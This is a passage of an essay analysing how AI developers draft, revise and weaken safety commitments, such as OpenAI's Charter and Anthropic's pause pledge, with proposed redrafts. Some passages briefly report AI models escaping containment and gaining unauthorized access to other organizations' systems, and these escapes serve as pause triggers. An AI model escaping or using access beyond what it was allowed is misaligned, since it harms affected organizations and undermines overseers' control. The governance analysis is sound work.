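OpenAI's promise to assist a rival that is close to building AGI provides much of its benefit early, by reassuring the rival. When the promise came due, OpenAI's directors would have to give up their company's position after much of that benefit had already arrived, so they would have less reason to keep it. A company also has less reason to keep promises that attract staff, such as OpenAI's early promise of openness, after the recruits have settled in.

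The theory fits Anthropic's pause pledge less well. A pause does most of its good once it happens, by preventing an accident or an attack, so a company that cares about the end has a reason to pause even if it never promised to. Anthropic's delay in November is an example. Before any pause, the pledge helped only to the extent that it reassured employees or encouraged governments and other companies to adopt similar rules.

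Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, because everyone can see when a policymaker breaks one. They also suggested making rules slow to change except in emergencies, such as by having new ones take effect after two years. But two years is a long time in AI. Two years before Anthropic dropped its pledge, its policy still required the unworkable sixfold safety buffer. A slow amendment rule would have made the pledge and the buffer equally hard to change.

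### Deciding in advance or afterward

Choosing what a charter should fix is similar to a choice in law that Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated as a question of timing. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, lawmakers decide what is allowed before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a judge makes most of that decision afterward.

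Rules are harder to write than standards because someone has to decide the right answer in advance. They are easier to follow and apply, and people are more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out what it requires. A rule is worth the effort when it will govern many similar cases. For rare and varied cases a standard is usually better, since lawmakers don't have to solve problems that may never arise.

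By this reasoning, Anthropic's testing schedule was a good subject for a rule, because tests recur every few months and have a lot in common. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival would apply once at most, which gives OpenAI some excuse for leaving the details until later. But that excuse is weaker than a legislature's would be, because judges decide what a legal standard requires, while OpenAI would normally interpret its own promise. The stakes are also high enough to have justified a few more months of drafting.

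Kaplow separated this question of timing from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule can contain many exceptions, and a standard can be crude. Fixing a method in advance therefore doesn't require a single blunt test. A ban on autonomous weapons, for example, can include an exception for shooting down missiles.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024) applies the same distinction to the regulation of advanced AI. Specific rules are easier to enforce but can quickly go out of date, and they encourage companies to tick boxes. Broad principles are more adaptable but more expensive to enforce. The chapter recommends choosing the level of detail separately for each requirement and reconsidering it over time. A charter can also do this, for example by stating exactly which uses the organization forbids while leaving its testing methods open.

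### Who decides about the gaps

Even a carefully drafted promise will leave something out. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, a revised version of his Nobel lecture in economics, Hart (2017) observed that real contracts are badly worded and omit important things. He argued that a critical question is therefore who has the right to decide about whatever is missing.

In his example, a power plant locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities to list. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash, and the contract lets the mine supply coal full of it. The mine's owner can charge a high price for switching to cleaner coal because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive. A plant owner who expects this may build at an equal distance from several mines, despite higher transport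 costs, or may buy the mine.

People who rely on an AI organization's charter are in a position similar to the plant's. A researcher who has spent five years at a laboratory, or a developer whose product depends on its models, can't easily leave when its executives settle an ambiguity in the charter in the company's favor. Most of these people have no right to decide what the charter leaves open, and unlike the plant's owner, they can't buy that right.

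Giving outsiders control can also discourage insiders from looking for improvements. If the power plant buys the mine, the mine's manager needs the new owner's permission to try a more efficient way of running the mine. The owner may demand part of the gain, so the manager has less reason to look for one. Researchers at an AI laboratory might likewise put less effort into finding better safety methods if an outside body had to approve each one.

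Hart described a compromise that investors often use. Their contracts with a new company can give them more control if its earnings fall below a set level, and return control to the founder if it does well. OpenAI had a comparable plan for its nonprofit to govern AGI, but gave it up in 2025.

Economists disagree about how much the theory explains. According to VoxEU, Hart largely moved away from it in his later work because of an argument by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. They showed that people who can't describe future events in a contract may still be able to write a good one if they can predict what the possible outcomes will be worth to them. OpenAI's founders could hardly have predicted that about AGI in 2015, and most of the people a charter affects never sign anything. The objection is therefore weaker when the theory is applied to charters.

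### An illustrative example

A small calculation shows how these considerations combine. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from any of the cases.

Suppose an organization adopts a method that has a 40% chance of becoming outdated. The organization can err by keeping the method after it has become outdated or by dropping it while it is still useful, and either error does 10 units of harm. If the organization always keeps the method, it errs 40% of the time, so the average harm is 4 units.

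Now suppose the organization has promised only an end. It always drops an outdated method. But the method is still useful in 60% of cases, and in half of those, competition and money lead the organization to drop it anyway. It therefore makes this error in 30% of all cases, with an average loss of 3.

Finally, suppose an outside reviewer must approve any change. The reviewer wrongly blocks 20% of the needed changes, which adds 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.8. The reviewer also stops most harmful changes, so the organization drops a useful method 15% of the time instead of 50%. That adds 0.6 × 0.15 × 10 = 0.9, for a total of 1.7.

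| Arrangement | Cost if the method becomes outdated | Cost if it stays useful | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the method regardless | 10 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Promise only the end | 0 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Outside review | 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Reviewer who approves everything | 0 | 5 | 3.0 |

The choice between a fixed method and a fixed end depends on the probability *p* that the method will become outdated. Keeping the method has an expected loss of 10*p*, and promising only the end has an expected loss of 5(1 − *p*), so the fixed method is better when *p* is below one third. At 20%, for example, the expected loss is 2 for the fixed method and 4 for the ends-only promise. Some of the disagreement about AI charters may be about this probability, with one side expecting methods to last and the other expecting them to go out of date within a few years.

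The case for fixing a method also depends on how tempted the organization would be to drop it while it is still useful. If the organization would drop a useful method only 10% of the time, fixing the method is better only when its chance of becoming outdated is below about 9%. If the organization would always drop it, that threshold rises to 50%. A charity with nothing to sell therefore has less need to bind itself to a method than a company about to list its shares.

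Review produces the smallest loss when the chance that a commitment becomes outdated is between about 16% and 64%, but only if the reviewer is reasonably good and independent. When two boards overlap as much as OpenAI's do, there is a real danger that the reviewer will approve everything. The loss then returns to 3, and the organization also has to pay for the review.

The least realistic assumption is that both errors are equally harmful. If dropping a useful safeguard could contribute to a catastrophe and has a loss of 40, the loss is 12 for promising only the end and 4.4 for review. Keeping the method regardless still has a loss of 4, so it is now slightly better than review. If keeping an outdated method has the loss of 40 instead, as it might for a promise to publish the weights of every future model, promising only the end is best, with a loss of 3, compared with 4.1 for review and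 16 for the fixed method.

The calculation also leaves out the benefit that Kydland and Prescott emphasized. A promise to use a fixed method can influence rivals, recruits and donors before anyone has to decide whether to keep it. That benefit depends on people believing the promise, and they have some evidence about whether AI companies keep their promises.

### Whether companies keep specific promises

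Researchers have scored companies on their voluntary commitments but haven't directly tested whether companies keep specific promises better than vague ones. The most detailed scoring covers eight commitments that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023 and that Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They then searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met each indicator.

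Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models' abilities and risks | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
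| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Testing models for dangers ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Working on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The abstract reports a score of 17% for protecting weights, apparently because it gives Palantir no credit. The high score for marking content is partly artificial, since companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

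The scores don't support the simple claim that companies keep specific promises better than vague ones. The promise to set up a program to detect insider threats is fairly specific, but at most two of the 16 companies showed that they had done it. "Advancing AI safety research" is very vague, and 12 companies received credit for it. Vague promises can look well kept because companies need to do so little to meet them. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct pointed the other way. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

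Cost and publicity may explain the scores better than wording does. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Some companies may have had security programs they didn't describe publicly, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues also couldn't know what the companies would have done without the commitment, so even a high score may not reflect its influence. The researchers recommended that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

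One specific promise is easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not done so, including all three Chinese ones. That record is unimpressive for a promise to publish a document, but anyone can identify the eight companies that failed, which would be impossible if they had promised only to take severe risks seriously.

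The 12 companies that published frameworks kept the promise, but they didn't necessarily commit themselves to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The study found many commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. Companies also write the commitments, define the risks and choose the tests, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which covers the White House and Seoul pledges, gives voluntary commitments a "failing" grade for accountability.

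Companies also tend to make their commitments less specific over time. Stelling and colleagues noted that xAI committed in February 2025 to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August said only that it "may" show outsiders unredacted documents. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by the example of AI progress at twice its 2020–2024 rate, but later replaced this with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates".

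In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured this tendency by comparing 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, and if those count as changes, the share falls to 48%.

Zhu also checked whether readers could learn about the changes from the companies' own accounts. For 64% of the changes, the company didn't clearly state what had changed and in which direction, and for 30% it gave no indication at all. Companies were less open about weakened commitments, failing to identify 70% of them clearly, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. These figures are less certain than the count of weakened commitments because AI models did much of the coding, no person besides Zhu coded the changes independently,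 and different models often gave conflicting judgments of how clearly a company had announced a change.

Stelling and colleagues praised Anthropic for explaining at length why it had removed the pause pledge in version 3.0. But Zhu counted 86 significant changes in that revision and found that Anthropic's account didn't clearly identify 58 of them. A reader could have understood the argument about pausing and still missed, for example, that Anthropic had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

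The framework scores also suggest which commitments companies could make firmly now. When Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion, the result was 75% for governance, such as audits and committees that oversee risk, but only 39% for analyzing and measuring risks. They suggested that companies can borrow governance practices from banking and nuclear power, while some methods for measuring AI risks may not exist yet. Even so, the median company scored only 20% on governance, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits.

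## How to draft commitments that bind and can be revised

A company can write firm rules about who decides and how, even when nobody can measure a risk well. Most drafting devices that make a commitment both binding and revisable are rules of this type. *The current state of RSPs* describes a demanding test for such commitments, the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts that advanced AI is especially dangerous. A safety policy passes if the company would still behave safely, or would at least fail "in a very visible and accountable way", with someone in charge of the policy who thinks the dangers are mostly nonsense. According to the post, nobody knows how to write a policy that passes without being extremely conservative.

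In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the version of the policy that dropped Anthropic's pause pledge, and replies that nobody should expect such policies to pass. He thinks they work because some people at a company take them seriously. But those people still need wording they can point to when colleagues disagree. The table gives sample wording for nine devices.

| Device | Sample wording |
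|---|---|
| Stated purpose | "We test every three months so that we notice when new techniques make a finished model dangerous." |
| Equal protection | "We may replace a safeguard only with one that protects at least as well against the same danger." |
| Review and expiry | "The board will review this rule by June 1, 2028. Any exception to it lapses after six months." |
| Easier to tighten | "The safety officer may add a safeguard at once. Only the board and the trust together may remove one." |
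| Delay | "A weaker rule takes effect 90 days after we publish it." |
| Disinterested consent | "No weaker rule takes effect unless people with no financial stake in the company approve it in writing." |
| Published reasons | "We will publish a marked-up copy of the new text and a reason for each deletion." |
| Competitor condition | "We may lower this safeguard if a competitor lacks it and we publicly admit that our work is no longer safe." |
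| Named judge | "The panel will decide within 14 days whether a model has crossed the threshold." |

### Keeping the purpose when the method changes

Stating a method's purpose helps readers judge later changes to it. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to test its models every three months "to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements", because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. When Anthropic doubled the interval in 2024, readers who knew this purpose could ask whether such improvements had slowed. Anthropic explained that the shorter deadline had rushed its staff, but that doesn't show whether the improvements had slowed.

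A company can get around this device by stating a purpose so broad that any method serves it. OpenAI's Charter presents publishing as one of the "public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI", a purpose that would fit almost anything. A company can also leave the purpose out, as OpenAI did with recruitment.

In its current policy, Anthropic promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time" for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic may still change the details of these safeguards. A promise like this stops a company from removing an outdated safeguard without replacing it.

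The weakness is that Anthropic decides what counts as equally robust. A company could strengthen one safeguard, remove another, and call the package as good as before. That would be harder if the old and new safeguards had to undergo the same test, such as having the same experts try to get past them. Anthropic also put its promise in a table column that, according to a footnote, only summarizes commitments from other parts of the policy, so a lawyer could argue that the promise adds no new commitment.

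A promise of equal protection also needs to allow weaker safeguards when the danger decreases. In 2023 Anthropic allowed for a model to move to a lower safety level if society's defenses against biological or cyber attacks improved.

A review date makes a company reconsider a rule, while an expiry date ends the rule unless someone renews it. With either one, OpenAI would probably have caught the sentence in its Charter that still describes 2018 publishing habits as current. But an expiry date on a safeguard is risky, because the company can drop its promise by doing nothing, and nobody has to defend the decision. It is safer to let exceptions expire and give safeguards only a review date, with the old rule in force until the company adopts a new one. Reviews can become a formality, with the board recording every year that it looked at the rule and changed nothing. Requiring the board to publish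 the evidence it considered would make this a little harder.

### Slowing down the weakening of a promise

Karnofsky wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", rather than hard to change every policy. A charter could attempt this by making policies easier to tighten than to loosen. Under such a rule, a safety officer could add a test on the day a new danger appeared, but removing a test would require more signatures and more time.

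People would then argue about which changes count as loosening. Anthropic could have called its move to testing every six months a tightening, since it intended each round to be more thorough. A sensible default is to treat every change as a loosening until someone outside the company agrees that it isn't. For some promises, neither tightening nor loosening is clearly safer. For example, a promise to publish more research is a stronger commitment to openness, but the research may also help an attacker.

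A delay between publishing a change and putting it into effect makes it harder for a company to loosen a rule just because a particular model is about to break it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz gave Anthropic some credit for breaking its commitments officially, which he thought was better than breaking them silently later, and especially better than "silently changing the RSP right before a release". In 2023 Anthropic promised to write changes into its policy "before they are implemented". It now only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the delay can be zero.

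If rule changes take effect only after a delay, a company can get around the delay by announcing a weaker rule long before it needs one, or by calling the change a clarification. Keeping the old rule in force for any model already in training helps, since that model is the most likely to have prompted the change.

Consent from people without a financial stake is useful because they don't get richer when a company drops a safeguard. Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers of its Risk Reports show how strictly a company can define independence. The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers, and anyone above them in their organization, can't be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone who works at Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice.

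A company can frustrate such a body without corrupting anyone, by leaving seats empty, sending a long document the night before a vote, or providing no staff. The wording should therefore make clear that silence doesn't count as consent, and that an empty seat doesn't reduce the number of votes the company needs.

A duty to publish reasons is already fairly common. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to be open about changes to their approach, "including their reasons" (*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*). Karnofsky says that after Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, staff considering a change often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. He thought this discouraged the company from making changes that would increase risk, while leaving it some flexibility.

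Organizations that want to hide smaller changes usually publish a long, candid essay that covers only the main one. A marked-up copy, or redline, makes every change easy to find. Anthropic lists redlines alongside versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its policy, but not alongside version 3.0, which ended the pause pledge. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a redline would have been hard to read, but a list of the promises Anthropic had removed would have served the same purpose.

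### Conditions about competitors, and who judges them

METR suggested an escape clause for responsible scaling policies from the start. In its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer could continue scaling if it believed that other developers' scaling posed an unacceptably high risk and it had exhausted its other options, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was "invoking this clause" and that its scaling was "no longer safe".

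This wording prevents a careful company from slowing down and letting careless ones take the lead. It also discourages the company from using the exception casually, because few executives want to tell a government that their own work is unsafe.

Karnofsky, who quotes the passage, now thinks the evidence would be less clear than the passage implied. A company in the "grey zone", which can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high, can't honestly announce an immediate danger. Anthropic was in that position over biological weapons. He also expected that nobody would act if a company did invoke the clause.

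A competitor condition is easy to abuse, because a company can cite a rival's weak safeguards without knowing much about them. Karnofsky accepts that companies know little about the models their rivals use internally. The default matters because it applies when nobody knows what rivals are doing. GovAI pointed out that Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards, which the company could lower if rivals didn't match them, while version 3.0 starts from weaker ones, which Anthropic will raise if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

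A company should also state any such condition prominently. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that if Anthropic had always meant its commitments to depend on other companies, "the RSP could have said that directly".

Someone has to decide whether any of these conditions applies. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that leading developers should be able to slow down or temporarily stop if safety work fell behind, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported. Anthropic accepted that such a pause would need a trigger, a condition for ending it and someone to judge both. A commentary published by the National University of Singapore objected that Anthropic had proposed none of these, and that a pause without criteria for ending it is "merely a deferral".

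Naming an outside judge takes decisions, such as whether a model has dangerous capabilities, away from people who would suffer if the answer were yes. Karnofsky said he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions. A company can still influence an outside judge by choosing what the judge sees or by asking a narrow question. The commitment should give the judge access to the same information as senior staff, set a deadline, and state what happens if the judge misses it.

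### The publication clause redrafted

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was publishing "most" of its research but set no test for publishing less. It could have written this instead:

> We publish our research so that outsiders can check our work and so that no single organization controls advanced AI. Within 90 days of releasing a model, we will publish its size, training compute, data sources and training methods. We will also publish our research on safety, policy and standards. We may withhold any of this if publishing it would significantly help someone cause serious harm, but not to protect our commercial position or because competitors in general might catch up. A committee of three people with no financial interest in OpenAI will decide what we withhold, and will announce the kind of information withheld, the harm it fears and how each member voted. Each decision to withhold lapses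 after six months unless the committee renews it and explains why. We do not promise to release model weights. Because we can never take them back, we will release them only after the committee finds that serious harm is unlikely. We may change this clause with the committee's consent, 90 days after publishing the new wording and our reasons, but the old wording will still apply to any model already in training. The committee will review the clause every two years.

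OpenAI would have promised to publish less than "most" of its research, but readers could have checked whether it had published what it promised for each model.

| OpenAI's decision | Under the redraft |
|---|---|
| Withholding the full GPT-2 for nine months, 2019 | Allowed |
| Offering GPT-3 only through an API, 2020 | Allowed |
| Withholding GPT-4's size, data and training methods, 2023 | Blocked, unless the committee found a specific danger in each |
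| Releasing the gpt-oss weights, 2025 | Delayed until the committee approved |
| Keeping its leading models' weights closed, 2026 | Allowed |

GPT-2's release would have gone much as it did, except that a committee would have had to approve each larger version. The committee might have asked why the August version was safe enough to release when the articles it generated were nearly as credible as the full model's.

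The redraft would have made the most difference to GPT-4. The committee could have withheld a training method that gave attackers specific help, but it is hard to see how anyone could do serious harm by knowing the number of parameters. OpenAI's competitive reason for withholding information would not have counted.

That result may have been bad for safety. The redraft deliberately makes no exception for Bostrom's argument that openness makes the race closer, because the argument applies to nearly everything a leading laboratory might publish, and such an exception would have left very little of the promise. If OpenAI had come to believe the argument, it could have asked the committee to change the clause. Readers would then have learned from the proposal that OpenAI was becoming more secretive, and why, before it began training the first model the change covered, instead of learning it from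 one sentence in the GPT-4 report.

### The pause pledge redrafted

Anthropic's original pledge was clear about the outcome, but the company judged its own compliance and could amend the whole text by a board vote. It could have written this instead:

> We make this pledge so that we never build a model whose dangers we cannot contain. (1) The Long-Term Benefit Trust will appoint a panel of three people, who may have no financial interest in Anthropic. They will see everything our senior safety staff see. (2) We will pause training a model, and any more capable model, if the panel finds that it needs safeguards we do not have. We will also pause if a model gets outside the limits we set for it during training or testing, until the panel finds that we have fixed the cause. (3) If the panel cannot tell whether a model needs safeguards we do not have, it may pause training for up to 60 days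 while we run the tests it requests. If it still cannot tell, we may continue, and the panel will publish its doubts. (4) A pause ends when the panel finds that the safeguards are in place. Every six months until then, the panel will publish what is missing. We will keep enough money in reserve to operate for a year without a new model. (5) The panel may end a pause early if it has good evidence that a competitor is training a comparable model with weaker safeguards, and that our waiting makes a catastrophe more likely. We must first have urged governments to stop all developers, including us, and have stated publicly that our training is not safe. This permission lapses after 90 days unless the panel renews it. (6) An annex lists our tests and the safeguards each danger requires. We may add to it at once. We may replace an entry when the panel agrees that the new one protects at least as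 well. (7) We may weaken this pledge or its annex only with the trust's consent, 90 days after publishing a marked-up text and a reason for each change. No such change applies during a pause or to a model already in training. The trust will review the pledge every two years, and it stays in force meanwhile.

The money in reserve puts a figure on the original policy's promise to plan financially for a pause.

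| Anthropic's decision | Under the redraft |
|---|---|
| Replacing the sixfold safety buffer, October 2024 | Allowed if the panel agreed |
| Testing every six months instead of three, October 2024 | Delayed until the panel compared the two schedules |
| Widening the exception for reckless rivals, October 2024 | Delayed until January 2025, and blocked without the trust's consent |
| Excluding sophisticated insiders from the security standard, May 2025 | Blocked for any model already in training |
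| Dropping the pledge, February 2026 | Delayed until late May, and blocked without the trust's consent |
| Postponing the training of its next model, November 2026 | Allowed |

The 2025 change to the security standard shows the harm the redraft might have done. Some people at Anthropic had believed the company was trying to stop even skilled employees with authorized access from stealing a model. Karnofsky thinks that goal was unrealistic in the time available. If he is right, the redraft could have halted Anthropic's training over a safeguard that, on the company's own analysis, did little to reduce the risk. The panel couldn't have waived the requirement, and the trust couldn't have changed it for a model already in training. A drafter who found this too rigid could let the trust make an exception for a single model if it published its reasons, but Anthropic would then have asked for an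 exception every time a deadline approached.

The 60-day limit errs in the other direction, since Anthropic could eventually continue without anyone knowing whether it was safe. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely would want the pause to last until the panel was sure, but evidence can stay ambiguous for longer than a company is likely to tolerate, as it did for biological weapons. The company would probably abandon a pledge that stopped all training for years over an unanswered question. In February 2026, when Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model could automate AI research, the panel could have ordered more tests and then published what it still didn't know.

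The redraft would also have given Anthropic less reason to drop the pledge. GovAI thought the company could either pause as pledged, use the escape clause, or drop the pledge openly. It preferred the last, partly because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little to the overall risk. Under the redraft Anthropic could still make that argument, but the panel would decide whether to accept it. Some safeguards may be impossible for years, in which case the panel could end the pause if waiting had become more dangerous than continuing.

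Under this trigger, Anthropic would have had to pause training in 2026, after its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, whether or not its leaders thought a pause necessary. Although such a trigger is easy to write with hindsight, Anthropic's 2023 policy already included a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use" as an example of the risks its containment measures should address. The policy didn't make an actual escape a reason to stop all training. The trigger also covers trivial incidents, but the panel could end such a pause within a day.

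### Whether a company can capture its judges

The main objection to outside consent is that companies can capture the people who give it. Both redrafts depend heavily on a few individuals, and a committee that approves everything is arguably worse than none, because it reassures the public.

Reviewers can lose their independence even if the company doesn't pay them. Karnofsky explains that many Anthropic employees have friends in the small AI safety research community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to review the company. A reviewer might hesitate to criticize people who may later fund its work. Karnofsky also worries that an unreasonable reviewer could do great damage, because the company can't easily rebut claims about confidential information in public.

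Drafters can reduce both dangers. If members serve one long term and can't be reappointed, they have less reason to please the company. If each member's vote and reasons are public, outsiders can notice when the panel never refuses anything. A rule against accepting donations from a company's employees for some years after a review would address Karnofsky's example, though it would also shrink an already short list of candidates.

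Independent access to information would help too. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access Anthropic has given evaluators as permanent. Those evaluators could tell a panel what the company left out of its briefing. But Anthropic granted this access voluntarily, and a firmer promise would state who could withdraw it and with how much notice.

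### Whether strict terms discourage promises

Strict terms probably lead companies to promise less. Karnofsky admits he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy in 2023 if he had expected people to treat later changes as dishonorable. Critics who punish every revision may therefore get weaker promises next time.

Companies could make firm promises only about things they can do. Karnofsky found that Anthropic's staff worked hardest toward goals that were ambitious but achievable. He compared this to how he runs five kilometers faster when he tries to beat his personal record than when he tries to beat the world record. GovAI suggested several firm commitments that Anthropic could feasibly have made, such as a minimum level of staffing or spending on its safety goals, and board approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability level.

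The safeguards that companies can easily promise may not be the ones that matter most. Anthropic's 2023 pledge attracted attention because it covered dangers the company didn't yet know how to handle.

Governments could also reward companies for accepting strict terms. Ball (2025) proposed that private bodies, authorized and overseen by government, certify the developers of the most advanced systems. Companies that chose to join would gain protection from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misused their models. Under such a scheme, a company that abandoned its commitments could lose its certificate and the legal protection with it, a far heavier penalty than public criticism. But a company that can't be sued over misuse also has less reason to prevent it. Certifiers might also compete for business by being lenient, so the scheme would depend heavily on how closely the government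 supervised them.

### When the people in charge want out

No wording can hold a company to a promise if everyone with the power to amend it wants to be free of it. Anthropic's board and trust could agree to delete the redrafted pledge, and it would end after 90 days. Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic could revise its policy at any time, since he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year. But it was difficult because he had to persuade colleagues, and a company with fewer doubters could have moved much faster.

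Neither redraft would ensure safe behavior under someone who thought the dangers were nonsense. But to weaken the text, that person would need other people's consent and would have to wait three months while the proposed change was public. The redrafts therefore come closer to meeting the LeCun test's other requirement, that failure be visible. A company can't be fully bound by a promise unless someone else controls the promise.

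*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building that control into the chips. The owner of AI chips could commit them to a set of rules for a fixed period, and a device would enforce the rules even if the owner changed its mind. Other companies could verify that the commitment existed. Each company would renew early to avoid a gap between commitments. Suppose two companies bind their chips for twelve months and agree to renew after nine. If one doesn't renew, the other has three months' warning that its rival may race ahead.

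These devices would suit rules that a machine can check, such as a limit on the computing power used in a training run. They couldn't enforce a rule that requires someone to judge whether safeguards are adequate. They would also enforce an outdated rule until the period ended, which is a reason to keep the periods short.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses how AI agents, which may one day run companies, could use software to bind themselves not to build systems above certain capability thresholds without sufficient safeguards, "so long as others do the same". This condition protects a company that makes the promise from being the only one to stop. The paper acknowledges that such tools help only if people use them, and that commitments can lead to bad outcomes.

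Companies could do something similar now by agreeing on a common judge. In one version of the scheme in Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, one auditor tests several developers' models, and the developers all agree beforehand to pause if any model fails. They resume once they reach certain safety thresholds. If a company left the agreement, the auditor and the other developers would notice.

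American competition law may prevent AI companies from agreeing to pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal without considering the reasons for it. Separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. Features that make an agreement effective, such as verification and penalties for leaving, are also evidence that it exists. Even a court that considered the reasons for an agreement might not accept safety as one of them. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because competing on price would endanger the public.

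A pledge that one company makes independently carries little of this risk, so the redrafted pause pledge would probably be lawful even though it mentions competitors. Matching pledges negotiated by several companies would be riskier. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. A company also couldn't amend a statute by itself, though it could lobby to change it. In June 2026 he saw no sign that Congress would soon pass such a law.
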